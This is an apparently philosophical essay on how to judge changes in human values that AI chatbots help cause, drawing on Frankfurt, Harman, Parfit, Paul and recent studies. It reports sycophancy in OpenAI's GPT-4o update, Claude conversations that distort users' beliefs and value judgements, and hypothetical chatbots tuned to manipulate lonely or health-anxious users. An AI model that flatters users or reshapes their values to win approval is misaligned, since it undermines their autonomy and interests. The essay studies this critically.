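# When AI changes human values: corruption, free choice or moral progress?

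## What the dispute is about

Parents, friends, religions, jobs and books all influence how people's values change over a lifetime. AI systems now do too, including chatbots that people talk to about their troubles and recommender systems that pick the next video or song. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how to judge a change in values that an AI system helped cause. Some see it as a corruption of the person, some as a free choice, and some as an improvement. The disagreement is hardest to settle when the people whose values changed are glad of the change.

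Suppose Ruth has given her weekends to a campaign for homeless people for ten years. She begins talking to a chatbot every evening about how tired she is, and after a year she cares much less about the campaign and much more about her own peace of mind. She leaves the campaign and feels better than she has in years. Her old friends there think something has gone wrong with her, and the Ruth of a year ago would have agreed. But her friends are judging her by values she has given up, while she judges herself by values the chatbot helped her acquire. If a whole country changed in the same way, so that hardly anyone still held the old values and nearly everyone was content, who would be in a position to call the change a loss?

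### Values, preferences and what counts as a change

In this debate, a value is a lasting view of what matters that guides many choices. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, similarly defines values as "deeper guiding principles", as opposed to shallow preferences that operate only in particular instances. A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Someone who ranks tea above coffee probably expresses no value by it, but someone who ranks a badly paid job in a hospice above a well-paid one in a casino probably does. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes momentary wants, goals that serve as means, commitments to being a certain kind of person and, at the most abstract level, values. Ruth's wish to stay in bed on a wet Saturday was a momentary want, and she campaigned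 despite it for ten years.

Value change is a change in what someone cares about for its own sake. Learning a fact or finding a better means to an existing goal can look the same from outside. A shopper who reads that a brand of tuna contains mercury stops buying it because she already cared about her health. A father who wants his evenings with his children switches from the car to the train because the train gets him home sooner. In both cases, an old value and new information explain the new preference. If the father instead came to care about his career for its own sake and stopped minding the missed evenings, his values would have changed, because his old values and new information would not explain the shift.

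Information can also change values. A man who learns that his brother has died may stop caring about his career, even though the news has no bearing on what he wanted from it, such as interesting work or good pay. So a chatbot that tells its users only the truth could still change their values, and checking its facts would not show whether it had.

Sharma and colleagues distinguish three ways an AI assistant can lead someone astray, using the example of a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The assistant might give the person a false belief by convincing them that the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might leave their facts right but shift their judgement of what matters, by pressing them, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs should override the protection of nature. Or the person might keep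 both facts and values straight but, for lack of time, ask the assistant to draft a public comment and send it even though it misstates their position. Only the shift in judgement raises the question of value change, though in practice the three will often occur together.

Some economists have doubted that values in this sense change at all. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that basic tastes stay fixed, and that apparent changes of taste, even in addiction and fashion, come from changes in people's circumstances and the prices they face. People who follow fashion, for example, always want social distinction, but different clothes confer it at different times. By the same reasoning, Ruth always wanted contentment and has now found a better way to get it. Nora Ammann works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. In the essay series *The Value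 Change Problem* (2023), Ammann objects that one can always invent a deeper, constant value behind any change, so inventing one explains nothing. The objection seems right, and the economists' account would not help much with the present dispute anyway, because Ruth's friends could still complain about where she now finds contentment even if she had always wanted it.

Endorsement is a person's approval of the values they now have. A standpoint is the set of values someone uses to judge a change, such as those held before or after it. Ruth endorses her new values. She has gained from their standpoint, but from the standpoint of her old values she has deserted people who needed her.

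### Three people who come to love jazz

Ammann uses three short cases to argue that the way in which a value arrives can matter by itself.

Daniel finds jazz boring. He goes to a concert with a friend who adores it and sleeps through parts of it. But he suspects he is missing something in the music, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. At first he struggles to pay attention. Over time he begins to hear the music differently, and eventually he loves jazz as much as his friend does.

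Elsa also starts out with no feeling for jazz. She joins a cult that venerates the love of jazz, and its leaders instil that love in their followers through coercive persuasion, using psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs. Finley has no particular attitude to jazz. A recommender system shows Finley one video after another about the joys of jazz, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about it.

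All three end up loving jazz, so if something is wrong in Elsa's case but not in Daniel's, it must be in how she came to love it. Ammann traces the difference to how far each person steered the change and could have stopped it.

The argument depends on stipulating that the value really is the same. One might doubt this about Elsa, since she may love her standing in the cult rather than jazz, and might drop jazz if the leaders took up opera. But this doubt doesn't settle the case, because even if she left the cult and spent thirty years listening to the same records alone, with every sign of pleasure, most people would still feel uneasy about how she acquired the taste.

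Finley's case most resembles daily life with AI, and Ammann calls it mixed. Finley had no inkling like the one that drew Daniel on, and watched the videos passively. The company probably recommended them more for revenue than to widen Finley's horizons, and such platforms can feed compulsive use, which makes it harder to step back and change course. But nobody drugged Finley or broke down Finley's resistance. The lack of an inkling also cannot count for very much on its own, because people often take on the enthusiasms of a new group of friends without meaning to, and few would compare that to a cult.

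### Three verdicts, two kinds of standard

Observers of a case like Ruth's tend to conclude that she has lost something, that she has made a free choice which others should respect whatever they think of it, or that she has made moral progress. These verdicts are only partly rival answers to one question. People who call the change a free choice are describing how it came about, while those who call it progress are judging her new values to be better. "Loss" can mean either that somebody or something improperly influenced Ruth or that what she cares about now is worth less than what she cared about before. In the second sense, she might well have chosen freely and still lost something.

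The ambiguity appears in research on AI. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that short talks with a chatbot changed the moral judgements of 53 young adults. They call people's uptake of values from AI "an alarming societal development". Their alarm seems to be about how the judgements changed, and in particular about the participants apparently not noticing. It can hardly be about where the participants ended up, because the chatbot pushed some judgements towards strictness and others towards leniency.

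A procedural standard tests only how a value change came about, while a substantive standard tests only whether the new values are better or worse. A legitimate value change is one that passes a procedural standard, whether or not the new values are good. Four invented cases show how a change can pass one kind of standard and fail the other.

| | The new values are better | The new values are worse |
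|---|---|---|
| **The process is good** | After months of reading and honest argument, a man stops despising immigrants. | After months of reading and honest argument, a man concludes that he owes the poor nothing. |
| **The process is bad** | A company tunes its chatbot to play on a lonely man's fear of losing its company, until he stops despising immigrants. | A company tunes its chatbot in the same way, until a lonely man who bore immigrants no ill will despises them. |

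The man who reasons his way out of contempt and the man whom a company frightens into it are easy cases. The other two are harder, though someone might deny that they are possible. If honest reasoning always led to better values in the end, the man who has written off the poor would not have finished thinking. And if a value is worth little to a person who does not understand the reasons for it, the lonely man's new tolerance is not much of an improvement. Both replies have some force, but neither is true by definition, so anyone who relies on one needs to argue for it.

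Ammann prefers the procedural question. When a person's values change, the framework by which they evaluate things changes too, so it is unclear on what basis anyone could call the new values themselves good or bad. Ammann accepts the drawback that a defender of legitimacy would have to refuse to press a button that would magically make everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button somehow worked through a process that was legitimate for each person affected. Ammann would still keep the standard, fearing much worse outcomes without it.

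Judging a change in values by its process still depends on some standpoint, because anyone who does so must care whether people direct their own changes. Elsa may no longer care about that after the cult has changed her.

The same difficulty affects an earlier proposal. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) suggested that researchers should distinguish between preference change, permissible preference change and outright preference manipulation. They use "preference" for any mental process, conscious or not, that makes someone like or dislike something, so the term covers values as well as tastes and habits. They judge a change by looking at two further kinds of preference. Meta-preferences are about which preferences to have, as when someone has racist instincts and wishes they did not. Preference-change preferences are about how preferences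 form. Someone might want to be rid of a racist instinct but object to losing it through subliminal messages. On an account of autonomy that Franklin and colleagues take up, learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable, while subliminal influence and induced addiction are unacceptable because the person cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preference.

The proposal sensibly treats change in itself as neither good nor bad. But it leaves most decisions about which changes are acceptable to a proposed field called "Preference Science". Meta-preferences can also change. If a year of conversations changes both what Ruth wants to want and how she thinks wants should form, she may pass both tests by her new standards but fail them by her old ones.

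### Why AI makes the question pressing

Missionaries, schoolteachers and advertisers changed people's values long before chatbots existed, and every standard in this dispute also applies to them. AI is a harder case for several reasons. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems will unavoidably shape preferences and values as they become more capable, personalised and persistent. A sermon lasts an hour and is the same for the whole congregation, whereas Ruth's chatbot responded to her particular worries evening after evening, with no one else there to disagree.

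AI models also reach a very large number of people. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in July 2026 that its models reach more than one billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). A bad teacher affects a few hundred pupils, and their other teachers influence them in different ways. A slight but constant influence from one widely used model could shift the values of a large part of a population in the same direction, including many of the friends and neighbours who might otherwise have noticed the change.

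Developers cannot avoid the question by building systems that keep everyone's values as they are. An assistant that talked Ruth back into the campaign whenever she wavered would also be shaping her values, and one built to protect Daniel's existing tastes would have kept him from jazz. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), a workshop version of the argument, Ammann therefore says that AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate value change.

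Finally, developers sometimes train these systems on the approval of the same people the systems influence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this went wrong with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. In this kind of training, developers score the model's answers using a set of reward signals, then adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI believes the added signal contributed to this, in combination with other changes. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it in advance liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company began to withdraw the update within days.

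Sharma and colleagues found something similar in feedback from users of Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions received thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. Neither finding shows that anyone's values changed, and giving a single reply a thumbs-up is much weaker than endorsing a value. But the most obvious defence of Ruth's change is that she is glad of it. If the developers trained her chatbot to please her, her gladness is weaker evidence than it would be if she had changed after a year of talks with someone who had nothing to gain by it.

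## Does the changed person's approval settle the matter?

Ruth is glad that she left the campaign, and many people would say that her gladness ends the discussion. Written out in steps, their argument is:

1. Each person is the authority on their own values.
2. Ruth approves of the values she has now, and of having come to hold them.
3. Nobody else's opinion can override the verdict of the person with authority.
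4. So nobody else has standing to call her change a loss.

The argument has considerable merit and belongs to a long liberal tradition. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that even the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Ruth's friends see that she misses meetings, but they didn't share the nights she lay awake before meetings, and they don't know what ten years without a free weekend did to her.

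People who have overridden this kind of approval also have a bad record. Parents have told daughters who left a strict church that the world had corrupted them, and doctors once treated gay men as ill however content they were. The daughters and the patients understood their own lives better than the people correcting them. A rule that let outsiders dismiss a person's approval whenever they disliked what that person approved of would mostly serve powerful outsiders, and few of them would apply it to themselves. Ruth's friends got their values from parents, teachers and each other, and nobody asks them to prove that these influences did not corrupt them.

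These are good reasons to leave Ruth alone, but the argument is meant to show more than that. Ruth probably knows best what she values, and how she spends her weekends is certainly her decision. She could still be mistaken, just as a man has the final say on whom he marries but his sister may be right that he is making a mistake. Some of the loss may also fall on other people. If the campaign used to find forty beds every winter and now finds thirty, Ruth's contentment doesn't help the ten people left outside. Even to show that Ruth herself has lost nothing, a defender of the argument has to explain why her approval should count for so much.

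### The willing addict

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* gives the best-known explanation. People have first-order desires, such as a desire for a drink or for a morning in bed. They also have second-order desires, which are about their other desires and correspond to the meta-preferences that Franklin and colleagues describe. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act, and he thinks that having such volitions is essential to being a person.

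Frankfurt describes three drug addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. If he takes the drug anyway, he can say that he was moved by "a force other than his own", a phrase that the political theorist Christian Rostbøll quotes. The wanton addict does not care which of his desires wins. The willing addict is happy with his craving and would try to get it back if it began to fade.

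Frankfurt thinks the willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he approved of it. But the addict still takes the drug freely, in Frankfurt's view, because he has made the desire his own by approving of it. Approval can therefore make a desire someone's own even if it did not produce the desire. If Ruth wants peace of mind, and wants that desire to run her life, then on this account the value is hers, regardless of the chatbot's part in it.

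In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just one more desire. If the craving needs approval before it counts as the addict's own, the approval seems to need a further approval, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that a person can stop the series by committing themselves decisively. He later compared this to checking a sum. Someone who has checked it twice and has no doubt left has a reason to stop, even though they could check again. In later work he said it is enough for the person to be satisfied, meaning that they have no interest in changing their state of mind.

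This may stop the regress, but whatever changes a desire can also change the person's approval of it, which was already a problem for meta-preferences. Suppose that over the year the chatbot not only praised rest but also taught Ruth to treat guilt as a symptom of burnout and to distrust any wish to go back. Asking whether she approves would then be like checking a ruler against another ruler from the same faulty mould. Similarly, Elsa, whom the cult drugged into loving jazz, presumably also wants to love it and is satisfied.

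Frankfurt accepted this consequence. In a 2002 reply to the philosopher John Martin Fischer, he wrote that a manipulator might give someone an entirely new character, and that this person would then be morally responsible for acting on it. He reasoned that everyone's character is formed by circumstances nobody chose. His position is consistent, but it concerns only responsibility. Elsa may be responsible for spending her rent on records, and the cult may still have seriously wronged her.

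A defender could require more than satisfaction, namely reflective endorsement, which is approval that survives a critical look at the value and where it came from. This is a better test, because Ruth could reread a year of conversations, ask whether the chatbot was flattering her, and might be shocked. But if she now believes that guilt is a symptom, she will probably see the chatbot as a patient friend who was curing her of it.

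### Sour grapes

A person's approval can be unreliable even when nobody has manipulated them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, which is one that has shrunk or shifted to fit limited options. Its preference changes without its noticing, as a way of easing its frustration. Elster contrasted this with people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as a Stoic might.

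The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described a much graver case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). In India, she met severely malnourished women in a village without a reliable supply of clean water. They had come to see their situation as normal, and apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to think about it. A survey of their satisfaction would have missed most of what was wrong with their lives.

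Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), is more cautious about what such cases show. She reserves the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that are at odds with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up if conditions improved and they could think them over. She warns against assuming that deprived people cannot think for themselves. A woman who eats last and least may be giving up food in return for her family's goodwill, which may be a sensible choice among bad options even if it looks like a warped value.

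Philosophers disagree about what makes adaptive preferences a problem. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) describes many competing explanations, and discusses Dale Dorsey's view that the topic is a distraction, because whatever is wrong in these cases comes from something other than the adapting. Dorsey has a point, since people adapt to limits all the time. Someone who gives up on becoming a professional footballer at thirty and comes to love coaching has not suffered a misfortune. In Nussbaum's village, most of what is wrong is the lack of water and food.

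Telling a woman that her preferences are adaptive can also seem disrespectful, as if her word did not count. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, tries to avoid this by placing requirements on the options open to a person, but none on the option she ends up preferring. This suits Ruth's case quite well, because one can ask what else was on offer when she came to love peace and quiet without calling that love unworthy. If the campaign had no money, nobody to share her shifts and no way to give her six months off, her new value may have adapted to the only relief available, a chatbot at eleven at night. Her friends could test this by offering her one weekend a month with proper support. If her old concern came back, her approval had been partly a response to having no better choice.

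If it did not come back, the case would be harder. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and good from another. "Prudentially" here refers to the person's own good, leaving aside what they owe to others. The argument depends on transformative experiences, which change what people care about in ways they could not have understood beforehand.

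Suppose an eighteen-year-old girl wants to be a doctor, but her family forbids it and marries her off. By forty, she has come to care about running a large household, and she is good at it. At eighteen, the preference she was about to acquire was bad for her, because it would reconcile her to losing the life she wanted. But given who she has become, running the household may now be better for her than going to medical school. Both judgements can be true, so her approval at forty does not show that what happened to her at eighteen was good for her.

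In the abstract of a later talk, printed in Virginia Tech's *Rosa Terlazzo Speaks on Adaptive Preference Interventions* (2019), Terlazzo notes that on standard accounts adaptive preferences are always bad for people, so undoing them always leaves people better off. But if such preferences can become good for people, undoing them too late may do harm. Ruth's friends might be right that her year with the chatbot was bad for her and still be wrong to try to change her back.

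### Being glad afterwards

People often decide whether to do something by asking if they will later be glad they did it. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) starts *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* with a harmless example. She can work on a paper tonight or go to the cinema. She knows she will be glad tomorrow if she works tonight, so she concludes that she should work.

A fourteen-year-old girl considering having a baby could reason in the same way. She knows that she would love the child and be glad she had him. Hardly anyone thinks she should therefore conceive now, when waiting would make her a better-prepared mother and leave her more time for an education.

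Harman argues that the mother's later gladness is reasonable, not a mistake caused by love clouding her judgement. She can see that things would have gone better overall if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the life that has her son in it, because she loves him. At fourteen she has no son to love, so she doesn't have that reason yet. Harman makes the same point with parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby and later love the adult whose character deafness helped to shape. That example is more controversial because Harman assumes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which many deaf people reject.

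Harman traces the error to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if someone reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and expects to be no worse at knowing or evaluating things by then, they should have that preference now. The matching principle for beliefs is more plausible because beliefs aim at the truth, which doesn't change, so a later self with equal or better evidence is a kind of expert. But which preferences are reasonable can change as people come to love others and become different themselves.

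Harman's example of an army recruit is the closest to Ruth's case. A somewhat lazy and timid person who likes to challenge authority considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. Service would make them tough and respectful of authority and teach them to value those traits, so they would be glad they had joined. Harman does not accept that this means they should join. A person who stayed out might well be glad of that too, just as the girl who waits will one day be glad of a different child. If Ruth had never opened the chatbot and had stayed with the campaign, she might now be telling people that staying was the best decision of her life.

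Comparing how strongly people would approve does not help either, because the worse decision can bring the stronger approval. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely coping. A fifth child would leave all of them considerably worse off, but she would love it so much that she could not bear the thought of it not existing. If she decides against a fifth child, she will be mildly pleased with her good sense.

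Gladness can still be evidence. Harman thinks that being glad of a choice is usually a sign that it was right, because what usually makes people glad is that the choice turned out for the best. Gladness is not a reliable sign when something else explains it. A drug might make someone delighted with ruinous choices, or misleading evidence might persuade an explorer that a wasted journey was worth it. People may also be glad because they are attached to a particular person, or because they cannot identify with the person they would otherwise have been. That last explanation fits Ruth, who can hardly recognise the woman who spent every Saturday at the shelter. Her friends can accept that her gladness is sincere and reasonable, but point out that she would feel it whether or not the change was for the better.

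The same doubt applies to testimonials. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman can decide rationally about motherhood by relying on what others say about it. But she considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses, because they focus on how glad they are that their children exist and overlook that this gladness would be reasonable even if having children had not been the better choice. A company that collected ten thousand messages from users who were happy with how its chatbot had changed them would face a similar objection.

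### Defending answers one never gave

In Harman's examples, people are assumed to know what they prefer and why. Research on choice blindness suggests that people often don't. Choice blindness is the failure to notice when someone has switched what one chose for something else.

In *Lifting The Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 volunteers a paper survey asking how far they agreed with twelve statements, either about general moral principles or about issues in the news. When a volunteer turned over the first page, a patch of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to glue on the back of the clipboard and came away, revealing new versions, two of which meant the opposite of the originals. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.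 The experimenters then asked each volunteer to read three statements aloud, including the two reversed ones, and discuss the answers.

About half the participants did not detect the changes, according to Scientific American, and 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements. On at least one statement, 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original attitude. The effect is not limited to moral attitudes. *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* lists earlier demonstrations with preferences between faces, consumer choices, political preferences and people's accounts of their own psychiatric symptoms.

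In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Thomas Strandberg and colleagues tested whether misleading people about their own political opinions can have a lasting effect on those opinions. They secretly reversed some of the answers that 140 people had given on political issues, and participants corrected only about half of the reversals. When participants rated the issues again a week later, their attitudes had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had also had to give arguments for the answers. A second experiment with 232 people found the same pattern.

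The participants in these experiments sincerely endorsed views they had not held a few minutes earlier. Many gave reasons, but those reasons cannot have been the source of the views. If giving reasons also helps a new view last, asking Ruth to explain why her new life is better may strengthen her approval as much as test it. A chatbot that kept a summary of its talks with Ruth could start the same process by accident. If it told her that she had always needed quiet more than other people do, she might well agree and then find examples.

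Still, a survey answer is very different from a value. Some participants probably had no firm view on the questions, and people can normally trust a mark in their own handwriting to show what they think. Hall drew a hopeful lesson, telling the magazine that the study showed "how open and flexible people can actually be". Ruth spent ten years acting on her old values and made sacrifices for them, and reversing those values would take much more than an altered survey. The experiments give a reason to discount approval that is recent and has required no sacrifice, but they don't give the same reason to discount approval that someone has lived by for a long time.

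### A search for regret in 1.5 million conversations

If approval is such uncertain evidence, researchers who want to find corrupted values might look for people who have stopped approving. Sharma and colleagues, who supplied the example of the forest and the building project, did this on a very large scale, using conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine programming. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest from none to severe for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. On a test set, over 95% of its grades were within one step of a human rater's.

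A conversation scored high on value judgements when the user handed moral judgement over to the assistant. In one group of conversations about romantic relationships, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong, and the assistant called their partners toxic or narcissistic. The users accepted this, and some ended the relationship. Users in such conversations nearly always asked for the verdict themselves and seldom pushed back.

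The potential for distortion is only a risk, so Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of "actualised distortion", meaning distortion that had really happened. Their test depended on what the assistant might have distorted.

| What may be distorted | Conversations with severe potential | Evidence needed to call it actualised | Actualised cases in the December week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | The user now believes something false because of the assistant | 0.048% of conversations |
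| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | The user adopted a value from the assistant and later regretted or disowned it | None detected |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | The user acted on the assistant's guidance and regretted it or found the act untrue to themselves | 0.018% of conversations |

The percentages are small, but a hundred million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs. The above-average ratings for conversations with a potential for distortion came from a separate set of more than 500,000, which users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave about 80% of the conversations in this set a thumbs up. When a distortion had actually happened, users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, but those who regretted an adopted value or an action gave much lower ones. The rated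 conversations therefore seem to have included some regretted changes of value, although the December week had none.

Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the zero as reassuring. They could see only one conversation at a time, and a user who later regrets something may never come back to say so. They add that people can lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later.

But a longer observation period would not fully solve the problem, given how they defined distortion. Their instructions told the grading model to count a change of values as a distortion only if the user took on a value from the assistant and later regretted or disowned it because of the assistant's influence. If the user reflected on the assistant's view and felt that the new position authentically represented their values, the model was to class the change as "genuine moral learning". Clarity or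 relief about the new view, or saying "I've decided", counted as a sign of healthy development. Ruth is relieved, and she tells everyone that the decision was hers. If the chatbot had thoroughly corrupted her values and left her pleased with the result, this method could not have detected it, however long the observation period.

For beliefs, by contrast, the model required evidence that the user had come to believe something false, but not that they regretted it. The study could therefore detect people who were happy with their false beliefs. In one group of about fifty cases, users had adopted conspiracy theories and similar ideas. Some had ended relationships or lost money over them, but most still believed them and had no regrets. The researchers could judge beliefs by whether they were true, regardless of whether the user approved of them. They had no agreed standard of that kind for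 values, so they relied on the user's approval instead.

This choice was defensible, since Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, and the obvious alternative was to let Anthropic's own model decide which users had acquired bad ones. But it builds the first step of the argument from approval into the measurement. The zero result shows that Claude's users seldom voice such regret in the conversation where it arises. How often people end up content with values that are worse for them remains unknown.

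### People who regret an improvement

Someone who accepts all these objections can still hold that approval is necessary but not sufficient for a change to be acceptable. On this view, the change would have been unacceptable if Ruth had regretted it, but her gladness is not enough to justify it. This position is attractive because it gives the person a veto and leaves room for other tests.

The view that the changed person's approval settles the matter has difficulty with people who regret having become better. Suppose an honest teacher argues with Martin for months, and Martin stops despising immigrants. He then loses his oldest friends, because he no longer finds their jokes funny and cannot help noticing how they treat the man at the corner shop. He wishes he could stop noticing. Harman distinguishes regretting some bad aspect of a choice from wishing, all things considered, that one had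 chosen otherwise. Martin's regret is of the second kind, and he would take a pill to get his contempt back. He wants to be rid of his decency, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to be rid of his desire for the drug.

It would be strange to say that Martin has not improved just because he wishes he had not changed. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is a more famous example of someone who disapproves of the best thing about himself. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is a kind of theft. He comes to care about Jim, who is escaping slavery, and when he cannot bring himself to turn Jim in, he concludes that he is wicked. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the story in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) to argue that sympathy can be a better guide than a bad morality.

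A defender might say that neither Huck nor Martin has really changed his values, since each still condemns what he now feels. That may be right about Huck, whose principles never change. It is less convincing about Martin, whose new concern came from argument and now governs how he treats people, whether he likes it or not. The defender could also drop the claim about improvement and say only that a change is illegitimate if the person ends up rejecting it. But nobody deceived or pressured Martin, and the argument that changed him was still honest even though he lost his friends the following year.

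Harman leaves open whether a person could reasonably regret a choice that was best in every way they should care about, and she finds no clear case. Martin may not be one either, because he lost friendships that mattered. His regret may be a reasonable response to that loss, but it is poor evidence that his new values are worse than his old ones. If his teacher had been a chatbot, and he had written to it that it had talked him into a view he now disowned, he would have met both of Sharma and colleagues' conditions for a distorted value.

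## Judging between the earlier and the later self

Martin is a poor judge of his own change, because he wants his contempt back. Consulting people as they were before anything influenced them does not solve this problem. The earlier Martin despised immigrants, and if told that he would one day stop, he would have called it brainwashing. The earlier Ruth would have called her change a desertion. If a change were a loss whenever the earlier person would have objected to it, nobody could improve in a way they did not already want.

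As in Ruth's case, people's old values usually count against a change and their new values in favour of it. Daniel and Martin are exceptions, since Daniel wanted to love jazz before he did and Martin regrets a change he ought to welcome. Asking a friend to decide doesn't remove the difficulty, because the friend also has to judge the change by some set of values.

### A promise against one's later self

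In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of the man who remains as only his "corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

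Parfit thought the wife could plausibly believe that her promise was to the young man, and that the middle-aged man could not release her from it. Most readers probably want her to keep it. But it is hard to tell whether they side with the young man because he came first or because he is generous. Suppose instead that he had been a young landowner who despised the peasants, feared that age would make him soft, and signed a document that would evict them all. At fifty, he pities them and begs his wife to tear it up. Few people would want her to refuse, although the earlier self has the same claim on her as in Parfit's story.

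So the earlier self has no general authority just because it came first. But it counts in the young socialist's favour that he foresaw how the change would happen. He expected comfort and property to wear his ideals away, and a man who gives up his principles for that kind of reason has not found a mistake in them. His warning is useful evidence about their influence, whatever one thinks of his ideals.

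People can now ask an AI system to do what the nobleman asked of his wife. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget the instruction and help her order fast food. Like the wife, the assistant must decide which request to honour, but unlike her, it may have caused the change of heart. If its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, it could have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her to eat vegetables.

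### Choosing to become someone else

The philosopher L. A. Paul made this kind of problem prominent with the book *Transformative Experience* (2014). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such an experience teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have known without going through it, and also changes their core preferences and aims. Paul's main example is having a first child, but the book opens with the choice of whether to become a vampire. Vampires might tell you that they love their new life, but they are judging it by a vampire's preferences.

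*Transformative Experience* (Villiger, 2024), an overview of the debate, explains why Paul thinks such choices defeat the usual account of rational decision-making. On that account, a person assigns a value to each possible outcome of every option, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Paul argues that someone who has never had a child cannot assign these values, because they cannot imagine what being a parent would be like for them. Critics reply that people can learn a lot from similar experiences and from what parents tell them. One meta-analysis that Villiger describes found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.

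Suppose the critics are completely right, and a woman can foresee exactly how motherhood will feel. She still has to decide which values to use. By her present values, five years of broken sleep would ruin the work she loves, but by the values she would have as a mother, they would be a small sacrifice. Under standard decision theory, she should act on her current preferences, which weigh against having a child. If she has one anyway and applies the same rule two years later, it will favor motherhood.

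Paul's solution is to ask whether one wants to discover what the new life is like, however it turns out. Villiger reports that few philosophers have accepted it, partly because it doesn't help anyone choose between two transformative options. It also seems to miss what matters in a change of values, since by this test someone who is curious about life without a conscience might have reason to give theirs up.

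Ruth never faced a choice like this, because she never had two lives to compare on any one evening. She was only looking for somebody to talk to, whereas Daniel was working towards a value he only half understood, as people do in the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration. Ruth's year was more like falling in love, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to show how small steps can add up. Smiling at a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, and neither does having coffee or dinner with them, but after decades together a person may have changed in ways they could never have imagined.

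### Better off, as judged by themselves

Governments and companies that want to influence people for their own good have looked for a test that respects people's own judgement. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed one for "nudges", measures such as reminders and default options that steer people but leave them free to choose otherwise. Their test is that a nudge should make people better off, as judged by themselves.

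The test works well when people's judgments stay the same over time. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) gives the example of Luke, who has heart disease and forgets his pills. His doctor texts him reminders, and he is glad of them because he wanted to take the pills before the reminders and still wants to afterwards. Ted smokes and wishes he could stop. The gruesome pictures on cigarette packets finally make him quit, and he approves of them both before and after.

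Mary's case is harder. She starts with no firm preference between a cheap health insurance plan and an expensive one that covers more. If someone automatically enrols her in the cheap plan, she likes it and has no wish to switch, and the same is true if someone enrols her in the expensive one. Each default therefore creates the preference by which she judges it.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the same thing happens with life-changing decisions. People might be happy whichever way they chose, so the test has no single answer. Harman's examples of mothers and army recruits showed that being glad of a choice does not prove it right. The problem here is different, because it faces someone who wants to do right by another person and must choose for them. The designer of Ruth's chatbot could build it to ease exhausted volunteers out of their campaigns or to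 help them carry on, and Ruth might thank it either way. Paul and Sunstein think that directly comparing people's welfare may settle such cases, though they accept that there are serious questions about whether anyone can compare the goods of such different lives.

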